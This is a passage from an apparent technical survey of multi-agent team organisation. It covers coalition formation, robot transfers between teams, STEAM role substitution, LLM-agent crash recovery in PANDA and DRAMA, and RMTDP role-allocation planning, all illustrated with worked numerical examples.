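A stable partition can still be poor. Suppose two agents share a task worth 6 and get 3 each. If another task worth 20 needs both of them, neither will move to it first, because an agent working on it alone gets nothing. The same problem stops DCOP agents from improving an assignment one at a time.

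GRAPE agents' preferences also depend only on how many others join them, so they don't distinguish a team of two pushers and a watcher from a team of three pushers. *GRAPE-S* (Diehl and Adams, 2023) makes the preferences depend on the service as well as the task. A second version, Pair-GRAPE-S, also considers coordinated moves, which can free two agents from the trap. The aim was to reach over 95% of the best utility in less than five minutes with hundreds of robots. Conventional auctions took too long even in a simulation with perfect communication. According to Diehl and Adams, their algorithms were the first to form coalitions in near real time for very large distributed groups with several services. *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) extended the approach to still larger groups with the LN-GRAPE-S algorithm.

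### Moving robots between teams

After coalitions start work, a robot may be more useful in a different one. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses Hamilton's rule from biology to decide on such transfers. Under this rule, helping a relative is worthwhile if the relative's benefit, weighted by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. The paper replaces relatedness with the ratio of the teams' priorities. If team 2 has twice the priority of team 1, moving a robot from team 1 to team 2 is worthwhile when team 1 would lose 4 and team 2 would gain 3, because 2 × 3 is more than 4.

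If the robots are identical and each one added to a team contributes less than the one before, repeating such transfers leads to the best overall allocation. This is no longer guaranteed when robots differ, and finding the best set of transfers becomes NP-hard. Because the rule is applied to each robot separately, it can also allow transfers that together make the overall result worse. In the example above, two robots might each pass the test, but add only 4 to team 2 if both move, while team 1 loses 9, giving a combined change of 2 × 4 − 9 = −1.

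Karam and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 14,400 small problems for which a program had found the best transfers by trying every possibility. The rule first excludes transfers that aren't worthwhile on their own, and the network chooses among the rest. On new problems of the same kind, it chose the right team for 90.4% of robots. Leaving every robot where it was would have been right for 82.3%. Of the robots that should have moved, the network assigned 67.2% to the right team.

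The network's main benefit is speed. With seven teams and 21 robots, exhaustive search took more than an hour to make one decision, while the network made five in 0.29 seconds. With 50 teams and 150 robots, the network took about 2.8 seconds per decision. However, exhaustive search is easy to beat on speed, and the study didn't compare the network with GRAPE-S or an auction.

The researchers also ran five pairs of trials with 15 small physical robots, eight for sensing and seven for fighting simulated fires. The robots put out the fires in all five trials when they could transfer between teams, but in only two when they had to stay in their original teams. In the other three, one region started without any firefighting robots, so the fixed teams could not have succeeded. In the two trials that both methods completed, the fixed teams finished slightly sooner because no robots spent time travelling.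 The trials show that transfers can correct a bad initial allocation, but a much simpler rule might have done so too.

### Which uncertainties coalition methods cover

Uncertainty about agents' capabilities is a particular problem when a team compares many coalitions, because the highest estimate is often too high. If 1,350 coalitions are all worth 10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the team will almost certainly choose a coalition that it values at 12. Agents can correct their estimates over time through Bayesian learning, but only for partners they try.

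An expected value can account for uncertain outcomes, but the preference for small coalitions discourages adding spare robots in case some fail. Suppose a task needs two working robots and each breaks down with probability 0.1. A coalition of two succeeds 81% of the time, and adding a spare raises this to 97.2%. CFLA2 would choose the pair because it assumes that no robot will fail.

Observation uncertainty affects Shehory and Kraus's agents in every round. An agent that misses the announcement of a new coalition may keep planning with agents that are no longer available. In GRAPE, an agent with outdated information may join a task that already has enough participants.

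Coalition methods mostly respond to task uncertainty by forming new groups when a task appears. Karam and colleagues' network plans only one decision ahead, so it may send a robot across the map just before a fire starts where the robot was. Keeping some robots free would help only if the team had some idea of which tasks were coming.

When agents with different owners divide up the evaluation of coalitions, an agent could hide a coalition that is good for the team but bad for itself. Sandholm and colleagues address this by having one randomly chosen agent repeat part of another's search, with a penalty if the results don't match. This can reveal that an agent skipped part of its search, but it relies on every agent already knowing the true value of each coalition.

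## Replacing team members and changing the organisation

Moving a robot from one team to another changes who does a job but not the job itself. If a restaurant's cook burns a hand and a waiter takes over the stove, a different agent fills the same role. The owner could instead merge two roles, let waiters give refunds without asking, or have the cook talk to customers directly. These steps change the organisation, which is the standing pattern of roles, authority and communication within which agents work.

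In *Oversight of Reorganization in Massive Multiagent Systems*, Hexmoor summarises three reasons that Matson and DeLoach identified for a role being vacant. The team may never have filled the role, its holder may have given it up, or a fault or an attack may have forced the holder out. The third case is the most difficult because the rest of the team may not find out that the role is vacant.

### How STEAM finds a substitute

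Tambe designed STEAM (*Towards Flexible Teamwork*, 1997) after a series of breakdowns in simulated helicopter missions. In one, the only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the orders assigned nobody to scout, and the company again waited indefinitely. The developers had written separate coordination rules for each situation they foresaw, but they hadn't foreseen these two.

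STEAM uses general rules instead. When a team starts an activity, its members commit to it jointly. A member that discovers that the activity has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose must make sure the others know before it leaves.

The developer also states how the activity depends on its roles. The activity may need every role or only one of several, or one role may depend on another, as when helicopters in formation follow a leader. These conditions can be combined, so if an activity needs "A or B, and also C", the team can carry on without A as long as it has B and C.

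Agents notice a failure by seeing a helicopter destroyed, by receiving a message or by finding that nobody holds a role. If the loss of one role has made the activity impossible, repairing it becomes a joint commitment of the whole team:

1. Each member looks for agents or subteams, including itself, whose capabilities match the vacant role.
2. It rules out any candidate whose present role is already critical to the team.
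3. A remaining candidate takes the role and announces this to everyone.
4. The new holder drops any old duties that conflict with the new ones.

If there is no candidate, the team declares a complete failure, which in the attack missions means flying home. With these rules, the company that had no scout found a subteam that could scout. The company whose scout had crashed could not replace it, but returned to base instead of waiting.

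The second step is a yes-or-no test, so an agent with a critical part in a minor activity is unavailable even if the vacant role matters far more. Tambe's experiments counted the messages sent and the rules reused, so they don't measure how good the substitutes were.

How much of STEAM a team can reuse depends partly on how well its agents notice failures. All 283 of its rules carried over from the attack missions to transport missions, but only 110 were in use in robot football. Tambe attributes the drop to the players being poor at recognising what others were doing, including when a teammate had failed to complete a pass.

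Keeping everyone informed takes many messages, which can also be risky near an enemy. STEAM therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 2 and there is a 10% chance that the others missed a crash. If confusion would cost 50, the expected loss from silence is 5, so the agent should report the crash. If it would cost only 10, the agent should stay silent. In practice, STEAM used rough values such as "low" and "high" instead of exact numbers. Teams that ignored this rule and always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that sent very few got stuck on the way to its target.

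### Leaving the decision to a person

A human supervisor may know of a better substitute than the agents do, but may also be busy. In 2003, Paul Scerri and colleagues presented a method that, as Nair and Tambe describe it, lets control over reallocation shift between the agents and a supervisor. The method treats filling a vacancy as a separate role, which either a program or a person can take.

Deciding how long to wait for an answer is difficult. Suppose the supervisor's choice of substitute would be worth 100 and the agents' own choice 70, and each minute of delay reduces the value by 5. The supervisor either replies after two minutes or not at all. Asking is then worth 90 if the supervisor replies and 60 if the agents have to decide for themselves. If the chance of a reply is 80%, asking is worth 84 on average, so the agents should ask. If the chance is below one in three, they should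 decide at once.

In Hexmoor's approach, the agents decide for themselves when to change roles, based on their skills, their preferences and how well they work with the agents around them. A human supervisor outside the team sets the norms they follow, such as whether to put their own satisfaction first. This takes less of the supervisor's attention than approving every substitution, but gives them less control over each one.

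### When no agent has failed

A team can perform badly even if every member does its job. Suppose a shop expects deliveries within 10 minutes, but they take 25. The supplier has the goods ready on time and the driver never stops working, but three other shops use the same driver. Replacing the driver wouldn't help. The shops need to add a second driver or coordinate their orders.

In *Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures*, Horling, Benyo and Lesser (1999) proposed that agents diagnose such problems themselves. Each agent has a model of its work that includes the expected duration, cost and quality of each step. When the results differ from these expectations, a diagnosis program searches a graph of possible causes, starting with symptoms that are easy to check, such as a late delivery, and moving on to more specific explanations. The agent then changes the part of the organisation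 that the diagnosis identifies, such as which agents it coordinates with.

The researchers applied this approach to a simulated network of producers, consumers and transporters. Unlike STEAM, the approach can respond to a gradual decline as well as an outright failure. But it can find only the causes that someone has put in the graph, and it depends on accurate expectations. If the agent should have expected the delivery to take 25 minutes, it will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

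### Other ways to reorganise

Nair and Tambe mention three more approaches from 2001. In one, Barbara Dunin-Kęplicz and Rineke Verbrugge divided teamwork into four stages: finding suitable agents, forming a team, making a plan and carrying it out. When an action fails, the team returns to the latest stage at which the problem can be fixed. If another member can do the action, the team only reassigns it. Otherwise it looks for a different plan, and if no plan works, for different members. This keeps as much of the earlier work as possible.

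In Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin's dynamic groups, agents can change who makes the decisions about a goal. One agent may decide for the others, they may decide together, or each may decide alone. For example, ships that share radio frequencies could agree on a plan while they have good contact, and each choose its own frequency when they lose contact. The ships and their jobs stay the same, but their decisions no longer depend on the failed link.

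Shaheen Fatima and Michael Wooldridge considered several organisations that each receive a stream of tasks with deadlines. One may have idle agents while another has to turn work away. Their system, TRACE, lets the organisations obtain resources from each other through a market. If a spare agent would let one organisation complete a task worth 40 and another complete a task worth 25, the first can outbid the second. The market changes the size of each organisation as its workload changes, even if no agent has failed.

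Robots can also trade tasks and responsibilities directly during a mission. Shen and Salemi (2002) allow this in *Distributed and Dynamic Task Reallocation in Robot Organizations* because some of the information the robots need becomes available only during the mission. In their preliminary results, trading improved efficiency.

Teams of language models sometimes reorganise just to save money. *AgentDropout* (2025) removes communication links and agents that contribute little from round to round. This reduced the amount of text the models processed and improved their results. The designer still has to define the roles and write their prompts beforehand, and the method isn't meant to replace an agent that crashes.

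### PANDA: swapping agents during a task

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) deals with crashes. Its system connects thousands of LLM agents, and a few of them form a team for each task. The team can recruit several agents for each capability the task needs, such as searching a database.

To detect crashes, each agent regularly contacts another. If it gets no reply, it asks several others to try. If they get no reply either, the agents declare the silent agent dead after a timeout and announce its removal. With reliable messages, the expected time to detect a crash is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the interval between checks. Checking every 10 seconds would detect a crash after about 16 seconds on average. An agent that learns it was removed by mistake can announce that it is still working.

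The team then replaces the lost agent. If a teammate has the same capability, it takes over the unfinished step. Otherwise, the agent that noticed the crash searches its own list of contacts and, if that fails, broadcasts a request. The plan divides the task into separate steps, so the team doesn't have to repeat completed ones.

How the team recovers depends on its communication pattern. In a star, a central agent hands out the steps and replaces workers that fail. It can also save its progress with another agent in case it crashes. In a chain, each agent does one step and passes the work on, but keeps a copy until its successor reports that it has passed the work on too. If the successor crashes before reporting this, the agent sends the copy to a replacement. The crashed agent may already have passed its work on, in which case two versions would continue down the chain. Each restart therefore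 gets a higher number than the last, and agents discard the version with the lower number. In a mesh, all the agents can communicate with each other, and they vote on plans.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA with 10 worker agents on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. In one test, at least one agent crashed during every task. PANDA still gave an answer, right or wrong, to every task in all three patterns (star, chain and mesh), while three other systems answered none. When every agent had access to all the pages, PANDA's score, which gives partial credit, was about 2 points lower with crashes for the star and 7 to 8 points lower for the chain and the mesh.

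The other systems scored zero because they couldn't recover from a crash. The test therefore shows that recovery is necessary, but not that PANDA's method is better than a simpler one, such as restarting the task with a new team.

In another test, one agent kept running but always returned an unrelated search result. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. "Half" means each agent could search only one half of Wikipedia.

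| System | All pages, no fault | All pages, one faulty agent | Half, no fault | Half, one faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 42.5 | 45.0 | 25.5 | 6.5 |
| AgentNet | 67.5 | 1.0 | 43.5 | 22.5 |
| Internet of Agents | 72.5 | 24.5 | 62.0 | 11.0 |
| PANDA, star | 66.5 | 64.0 | 45.5 | 49.5 |
| PANDA, chain | 64.5 | 58.5 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| PANDA, mesh | 70.0 | 69.5 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

With a faulty agent, PANDA lost at most 6 points, while AgentNet and Internet of Agents lost between 21 and 66.5. Magentic-One can't replace a faulty agent, but it did no worse with one when the other agents could search all the pages. Overlapping knowledge can therefore protect a team even when it can't replace the faulty agent. When each agent had half the pages, PANDA's star and chain arrangements scored higher with a faulty agent than without one. This could be chance, or the replacement agents may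 have brought access to the other half.

A central agent in PANDA judges each result and can replace a worker that repeatedly gives bad ones. Unrelated search results are easy to spot, but a worker that gives plausible wrong answers would be much harder to catch.

### DRAMA: a queue of backups

*DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses substitutes before anything goes wrong. Its LLM agents do household tasks in a simulated home. The system scores each agent for each task by how free the agent is and how close it is to the task's likely location, then finds the best assignment with the Hungarian method. It counts each agent twice so that the agent can take two tasks.

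For each task, the system then ranks the other agents by the same score to form a "trust chain". The first backup watches the agent doing the task, the second watches the first, and so on. Agents regularly signal that they are working. If an agent's signals stop, the next agent in the chain takes over.

This makes a takeover quick, but agents close to the task score higher, so in a real building a fire or a radio dead spot could disable both the agent and its first backup. A designer could avoid this by requiring the backup to be in another room, although it would then have a longer trip to the task.

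The tests of DRAMA used three to five agents, some of which left, joined or returned during the work. DRAMA was the only one of six systems that could finish after an agent dropped out, because the other five had no way to hand over that agent's unfinished tasks. The researchers then gave all the systems information about the goal and the progress so far, and compared their speed. In the six settings where the team changed, DRAMA needed between 0.4% and 3.9% fewer steps than the best of the others. Most of its advantage therefore came from being able to hand over tasks rather than from how well it chose who should take them.

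Removing the trust chain raised the average number of steps from 57.2 to 60.9 when a team of four lost one member. But it also raised the average from 50.2 to 53.4 when all four stayed, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with recovery. The rate at which agents got in each other's way is better evidence that the chain helps teams recover. Without the chain, that rate rose from 2.6% to 4.4% of steps when an agent left, and fell slightly when nobody did.

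### Repairing later or preparing now

Hexmoor describes a classification of changes into those made before an event, to exploit it or limit the damage, and those made afterwards. STEAM's substitutions are made afterwards. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *R-COM-MTDP* (2002), object that such methods treat each repair as independent of later ones, although planning ahead could avoid some repairs. Changing roles also has drawbacks, such as the few seconds of tracking that a sensor may lose when it joins a new group.

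The six helicopters show when this objection matters. Sending one scout gives 2.5 expected arrivals and sending two gives 3.0, if nobody can replace a lost scout. Now suppose that, if all the scouts are lost, one transport can take over the scouting with probability q. This probability covers both whether the transports learn of the loss and whether they still have time. The expected numbers of arrivals become

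one scout: 2.5 + 0.5 × q × 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 + q

two scouts: 3 + 0.25 × q × 0.5 × 3 = 3 + 0.375q.

The two plans are equally good when q, the probability that a replacement is possible, is 0.8. If q is higher, the team should send one scout and repair itself when necessary. Otherwise, it should send the second scout at the start. Reacting to failures can be the better policy, but only when the team detects them reliably and has time to act.

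The usual reply to the objection is that reactive methods don't need such probabilities, which may be hard to estimate for a new kind of mission. Nair and Tambe accept that reactive methods avoid this work, but point out that they still need a model of the problem. STEAM's developer, for instance, has to specify which roles are essential and what each one requires. Reactive rules also help with failures that nobody thought to assign a probability, such as orders that leave out the scout. To measure what a team loses by not looking ahead, Nair and colleagues expressed STEAM's rule as a policy in a probabilistic model, so that they could compare it numerically with other policies.

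PANDA and DRAMA take a middle course by preparing backups without calculating the chance that the team will need them. This makes sense when serving as a backup takes an agent away from little other work. An LLM agent can stand by for one team while it works for another, but a helicopter that serves as a spare scout can't carry cargo. Knowing how often agents fail becomes more useful as backups have to give up more of their other work.

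### Uncertainty during repairs

These methods respond to outcome uncertainty after an action fails or an agent is lost. PANDA can also give the same step to several agents and accept the first successful result. If three agents each crash independently one time in ten, all three crash on average once in a thousand attempts. But agents that depend on the same model or server may fail together, in which case the extra agents add little protection.

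Uncertain observations affect repairs most. A missed failure leaves a role empty, while a false alarm can put two agents in the same role. PANDA reduces false alarms by having several agents check, and DRAMA relies on one backup to watch for missing signals. STEAM's leader repeats a message if nobody answers, but Tambe describes reaching a shared belief over unreliable channels as an open problem. LA-DCOP also depends on the team noticing a lost token.

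Uncertainty about what agents can do receives less attention. STEAM checks whether a substitute can do the job, and DRAMA takes into account the substitute's workload and distance but not its skill. In PANDA, existing members vouch for a newcomer by signing a certificate that lists its identity and advertised capabilities, but they check its identity and not its skill.

To handle uncertainty about tasks, STEAM treats a new task without an owner like a vacant role, and TRACE moves resources to the organisations that are short of them. Neither keeps agents free for tasks that are likely to appear soon.

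Recruiting a replacement can also break that agent's other commitments. STEAM checks a candidate's duties to its current team, which is enough if the agent has no other duties. PANDA's agents have different owners and can work for several teams at once, so PANDA contacts twice as many candidates as it needs, asks each how many teams it belongs to, and recruits those with the fewest. An agent could exaggerate this number to avoid work, and the number is only a rough guide to workload because one demanding task can take longer than five small ones.

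## Planning for failure when roles are assigned

The best first assignment for the six helicopters depends on q, the probability that, if all the scouts are lost, a transport finds out in time to take over. If only one replacement is possible, starting with two scouts gives 3 + 0.375q expected arrivals, and starting with one gives 2.5 + q. The team should therefore start with two scouts when q is below 0.8 and with one when it is above.

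Looking further ahead can change the choice again. Suppose the transports can also replace a lost replacement, with the same probability q each time. Let W(t) be the expected number of arrivals once the team has no scouts and t transports. With probability q, one transport takes over the scouting. Half the time it survives and the other t − 1 transports arrive. Otherwise it crashes and leaves the team in the same position with t − 1 transports. This gives

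W(t) = q × (0.5 × (t − 1) + 0.5 × W(t − 1)),

with W(1) = 0, because a single transport has nobody to scout for. If q is 0.72, W(4) is 1.39 and W(5) is 1.94. Starting with one scout is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1.94 = 3.47 arrivals, and starting with two is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 3.35. A planner who considered only one replacement would have preferred two scouts, by 3.27 to 3.22. The break-even value of q falls from 0.8 to about 0.61.

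### A planning model with roles

The full mission has three routes, a deadline and transports that may each see different things, so one short formula no longer covers it. Nair and Tambe describe such missions with a Role-based Multiagent Team Decision Problem (RMTDP), which has seven parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the helicopter mission |
|---|---|---|
| S | possible states of the world | the time, and each helicopter's role, route, location and condition |
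| A | actions | join a scouting party, choose a route, move forward |
| P | probability that the agents' joint action turns one state into another | a scout crashes with probability 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 per step, depending on the route |
| Ω | possible observations | a scout is flying, a scout has crashed, a route is clear |
| O | probability of each combination of observations | a waiting transport sees a crash with probability 0.96 to 0.98 |
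| R | reward, shared by the whole team | 75 for a transport that arrives, 5 for a scout that arrives, −50 for a lost helicopter, −10 for a change of role |
| RL | roles | transport, or scout on route 1, 2 or 3 |

Distinguishing role-taking actions, such as joining a scouting party, from role-execution actions, such as moving forward, lets the designer set a separate penalty for changing roles. A transport that becomes a scout, for example, has to dump its cargo and load scouting equipment. The state records every agent's current role, which determines the execution actions that agent may choose. An agent knows its own role but may not know its teammates' roles.

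Each agent follows a policy, which specifies its next action for every sequence of observations it could have made. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps. Since these policies include later changes of role, a full solution would determine the first assignment and all reassignments together.

The model represents outcome uncertainty with P and observation uncertainty with O. A designer can also include tasks that may not exist, if their probabilities are known. In Nair and Tambe's disaster-rescue version, the team knows the total number of civilians and the probability of each split between the fires, but not how many are at each fire. The model doesn't include commitment uncertainty, because the agents share one reward and have no private costs.

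### Why an exact solution is out of reach

Nair and Tambe prove that it is NEXP-complete to decide whether any set of policies earns at least a given expected reward. A polynomial-time method might still exist for the NP-hard problems in earlier sections, but mathematicians have proved that none exists for NEXP-complete problems.

A single agent with noisy sensors has an easier problem. It knows what it has done, so it can summarise everything it has seen as a list of probabilities for the possible states. A team member doesn't know what its teammates have seen or done, so it may need its whole history of observations. The number of possible role-taking policies for the team is

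(|Υ|^((|Ω|^T − 1) / (|Ω| − 1)))^n,

where |Υ| is the number of role-taking actions, |Ω| the number of possible observations, T the number of steps and n the number of agents. The fraction counts the histories for which an agent needs an instruction. With two role choices, two observations and three steps, each agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories and so 2^7 = 128 policies. Six agents have 128^6, or about 4.4 trillion, combinations of policies. A fourth step raises this to about 10^27.

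Fixing what agents do within each role doesn't make the worst case any easier. A designer could create a separate role for every action, such as a "move forward" role in which the agent can only move forward. Choosing roles would then be the same problem as choosing actions.

The difficulty depends on what agents can see and tell each other. Nair and colleagues classified the possibilities in the 2002 forerunner of this model. In their table, P means that polynomial time is enough, and PSPACE means that polynomial memory is enough, although the time needed is probably exponential.

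| What the agents observe | No communication | Free communication | Independent roles, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| each sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | P | PSPACE |
| each sees the part of the state that concerns it | NEXP | PSPACE | P |
| none of these | NEXP | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Communication helps this much only if agents can share every observation without penalty. Roles are independent if no agent's actions affect another agent's situation, observations or reward. The roles in the helicopter mission are not independent, because the transports' safety depends on the scouts.

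### Leaving only the roles open

Nair and Tambe avoid most of this search by taking most of the policy from a team-oriented program, the kind of hand-written plan that Tambe, Pynadath and Chauvat used for their evacuation teams. In the helicopter mission, this program divides the team into a transport party and three scouting parties, one per route. It also divides the mission into parts, starting with the scouting, after which the transports fly along a cleared route while any remaining scouts finish their journey. Each part has conditions that determine when it starts and when it counts as achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

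The program settles nearly every decision. A scout keeps flying forward, and a transport waits until it learns that a route is clear. Under STEAM's replacement rule, a transport takes over only when the last scout has crashed. The only open choice is how many helicopters join each party, which gives 84 possibilities for six helicopters and 286 for ten. The search finds the best first assignment for this plan and replacement rule, but it does not consider other plans, which might do better.

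Evaluating even one assignment takes a lot of computation, because the program has to follow every possible course of events and every history of observations. Nair and Tambe reduce this computation by indexing policies by beliefs instead of observation histories. A belief here is a fact the agent holds to be true, such as "the last scout has crashed", not a probability. Suppose a transport receives one of two reports at each of ten steps. It could have 1,024 histories, but its decision about replacing a scout depends only on whether the last scout has crashed.

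In the helicopter mission, the number of beliefs grew linearly with the number of steps, while the number of histories grew exponentially. The advantage of using beliefs would disappear if a plan's conditions depended on everything an agent had seen.

### Excluding most of the 84 assignments

The search groups the assignments by their number of scouts and calculates an upper bound for each group, which is a value that no assignment in the group can exceed. It then evaluates individual assignments, starting with the group that has the highest bound, and discards any group whose bound is below the best value found so far. This is known as branch and bound. Nair, Tambe and Marsella, in *Role Allocation and Reallocation in Multiagent Teams*, an earlier account of the method, work through an example with six helicopters:

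| Scouts | Assignments in the group | Upper bound | Best value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | discarded |
| 1 | 3 | 4,167 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 6 | 3,420 | 2,926 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,773 | discarded |
| 4 | 15 | 1,926 | discarded |
| 5 | 21 | 1,179 | discarded |
| 6 | 28 | 432 | discarded |

The group with one scout has the highest bound, so the program evaluates its three assignments first. The best is worth about 1,500, which rules out the groups with zero, five and six scouts. Those groups contain 50 assignments, although Nair and Tambe put the number at 65. The program then evaluates the six assignments with two scouts. Sending both scouts along route 1 is worth 2,926, which rules out the remaining groups. This assignment is certain to be the best, and the program has evaluated only nine of the 84 to find it.

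The bounds have to be quick to calculate, or the search would save no time. The MAXEXP method, short for "maximum expected reward", adds up the highest expected reward for each part of the mission, as divided by the team plan. With two scouts, these rewards are 84 for the scouting, 3,300 for the transport and 36 for the remaining scouts' journey, so the bound is 3,420.

No assignment can exceed this total, but the three maximums may come from different assignments or depend on good luck. The transport part can start from the best situation that scouting could leave behind. The bound for one scout is far above the true value partly because it allows for five transports with a clear route, even though the lone scout often crashes before clearing one.

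Calculating the parts separately saves time because each needs only some of the information. The transport part depends only on which route is clear and how many transports are left, so the program can treat many different scouting outcomes as one.

The NOFAIL method calculates the bounds by assuming that no helicopter will crash, which leaves far fewer possible sequences of events to consider. The bounds are valid as long as failures never make a mission more valuable. The program still includes crashes when it evaluates individual assignments, so it reaches the same answer as MAXEXP.

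| Change in method | Helicopters | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| beliefs instead of histories | 7 | 12-fold |
| MAXEXP instead of evaluating every assignment | 8 | 16-fold |
| NOFAIL instead of MAXEXP | 10 | 47-fold |

Multiplying these factors would be misleading because they come from teams of different sizes. With histories, the program couldn't finish within a day for more than seven helicopters, and Nair and Tambe note that other experiments with such models often had only two agents.

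NOFAIL's large gain also depends on the mission, since crashes were a main source of uncertainty. Agents can't fail in the disaster-rescue version, so NOFAIL and MAXEXP are identical there. With five fire engines and four ambulances, MAXEXP was about 29 times as fast as evaluating every assignment. A rescue assignment includes a separate division of the ambulances for each report that the fire engines might send. Seven ambulances can be divided between two fires in 8 ways, so with four possible reports there are 8^4 = 4,096 plans for the ambulances alone.

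In the worst case, the bounds exclude nothing and the program does roughly twice the work of a plain search. The number of assignments still grows quickly with the number of roles.

### When to replace a lost scout

The search takes the replacement rule as given, so a poor rule can lead to a poor first assignment. Nair and colleagues therefore also used the model to compare replacement rules. They started with three scouts on the same route and three transports, then varied the probability of a crash and the penalty for changing roles.

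One rule came from STEAM and another from the robot football team FC Portugal, whose players swap roles when their combined utility would rise. In the adapted version of the FC Portugal rule, a transport replaces a scout if the expected benefit exceeds what the team loses by making the change and having one fewer transport, assuming that nothing else goes wrong. The benchmark was a policy with the best response to each failure at each time, with everything else fixed.

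STEAM came close to the benchmark when the penalty for sending a replacement was small or crashes were rare. When the penalty and the risk of crashes were both higher, the football rule did better than STEAM. STEAM's response to the second crash was the best one available, so its losses came from its response to the third. It always sent a replacement then, even if the helicopters could no longer meet the deadline. A better rule would account for the replacement penalty and the risk of further failures.

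This result is more useful than an overall ranking because it shows which decision needs to change. But the benchmark takes a lot of computation. With f kinds of failure and T steps, the program has to compare 2^(f × T) policies, which is 32,768 for three kinds of failure and five steps.

### Who supplies the probabilities?

Nair and Tambe's method needs a team plan, a full set of probabilities and a reward for each result. A person has to build the model, although the plan helps by showing which facts matter. The probabilities come from experts or simulations and don't have to be exact, since errors of 5% to 10% didn't change the helicopter results.

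The rewards are also a matter of judgement. With the values in the first table, losing one more helicopter is worthwhile if it gets one more transport through, because the gain of 75 exceeds the loss of 50. A commander might disagree, and the search could not detect this.

Tests can replace some of the guesswork. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates how often LLM agents fail on different kinds of request. In a simple version of this calculation, an agent fails f of n tests, and the estimated probability of failure is

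(a + f) / (a + b + n),

where a and b act as imaginary failures and successes from before the tests. Since nobody knows the right values for a and b, the method tries many and reports the range of results. Suppose a type of scout crashes in 8 of 20 trials. The estimate is 0.41 if a and b are both 1, 0.50 if a is 5 and b is 1, and 0.35 if a is 1 and b is 5.

The chance that a scout survives is then between 0.50 and 0.65. Without replacements, two scouts are best for any survival chance between about 0.23 and 0.75, so the team doesn't need a more exact figure. But the range from 0.50 to 0.65 accounts only for the choice of a and b, and the 20 trials could have been unusually lucky or unlucky.

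Language models can help write the rest of the model. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), a language model proposes short programs that describe how the world changes, what the agent observes and which results earn a reward. Another program checks them against recorded data, and the language model revises them. This method needed less data than standard methods that learn a table of probabilities, and it was more accurate than asking the language model for answers directly. One test used a real robot that searched for an object.

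*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that learns world models without recordings of the true state of the world. A language model receives a description of the task, a small set of past actions and observations, and a list of the kinds of object and action involved. The system keeps the candidate world models that best explain the observations.

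Both methods build models for a single agent. A team model also needs the probabilities (q) that particular teammates will notice an event. Rare failures are another problem, because a small set of recordings may not contain any.

### Later planning methods

Research on planning for teams with partial information has continued, mostly using decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). These models are like the RMTDP but don't have separate role-taking actions.

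A common approach is to improve one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. This never makes the team worse, but it can stop short of the best joint policy. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If each agent chooses A nine times out of ten, the other expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 from A and 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.4 from B. Both therefore settle on A, and the team earns 2 instead of 6.

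Their solution is to start with agents that favour high rewards, even unlikely ones. At first, each agent averages e^r, where e is about 2.72, instead of the reward r. Option A then scores about 6.7 and option B about 40.3, so the agents move to B. The method gradually reduces this preference until the agents maximise the ordinary average.

Sinha and colleagues also limit each agent to a fixed number of memory states, which serves a similar purpose to Nair and Tambe's beliefs. Their method came close to the best known results on several standard test problems. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but the model can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, it needs about a million states just to record which of 20 helicopters are still flying.

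*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) handles larger problems by assuming that every action has a fixed result. The assumption suits several robots finding their way through an unmapped forest, where the trees don't move. It could also suit a helicopter mission in which the only unknown is the position of the enemy guns, but it fails if a gun hits only half the helicopters that pass it, because flying past the gun then has no fixed result.

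*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) lets agents that have received different information each work out the same joint plan. The agents also estimate how much better the team could do if they shared everything they knew, and can use this estimate to decide when to communicate.

The helicopter example shows why the value of a message depends on the assignment. With one possible replacement, raising q by 0.1 adds 0.1 expected arrivals if the team started with one scout, but less than 0.04 if it started with two. A team that saves a helicopter by sending fewer scouts should therefore put more effort into communication.

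Robots may also be able to coordinate their roles without exchanging messages. *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Yang, Mehr and Schwager, 2021) describes a method in which each robot simulates what would happen if the team members followed different sequences of roles. The robot then looks for a combination in which no robot would do better by changing only its own sequence, takes on the first role in its sequence, and repeats the process a little later. In simulation, two robots used this method to carry an object past two walking people.

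Yang and colleagues, like Nair and Tambe, save work by fixing the behaviour within each role. But their robots have to know how the world responds to their actions and what their teammates prefer. The number of simulations also grows quickly. With three roles and three periods, each robot has 27 possible sequences of roles, so two robots have 729 combinations and three have 19,683. If several combinations are stable, robots that start their search from different random points could settle on different combinations.

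### Learning roles by trial and error

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents practise in a simulator and gradually adjust their policies to earn more reward. Designers don't have to write down the probabilities, but they still have to build a simulator in which failures happen about as often as in reality.

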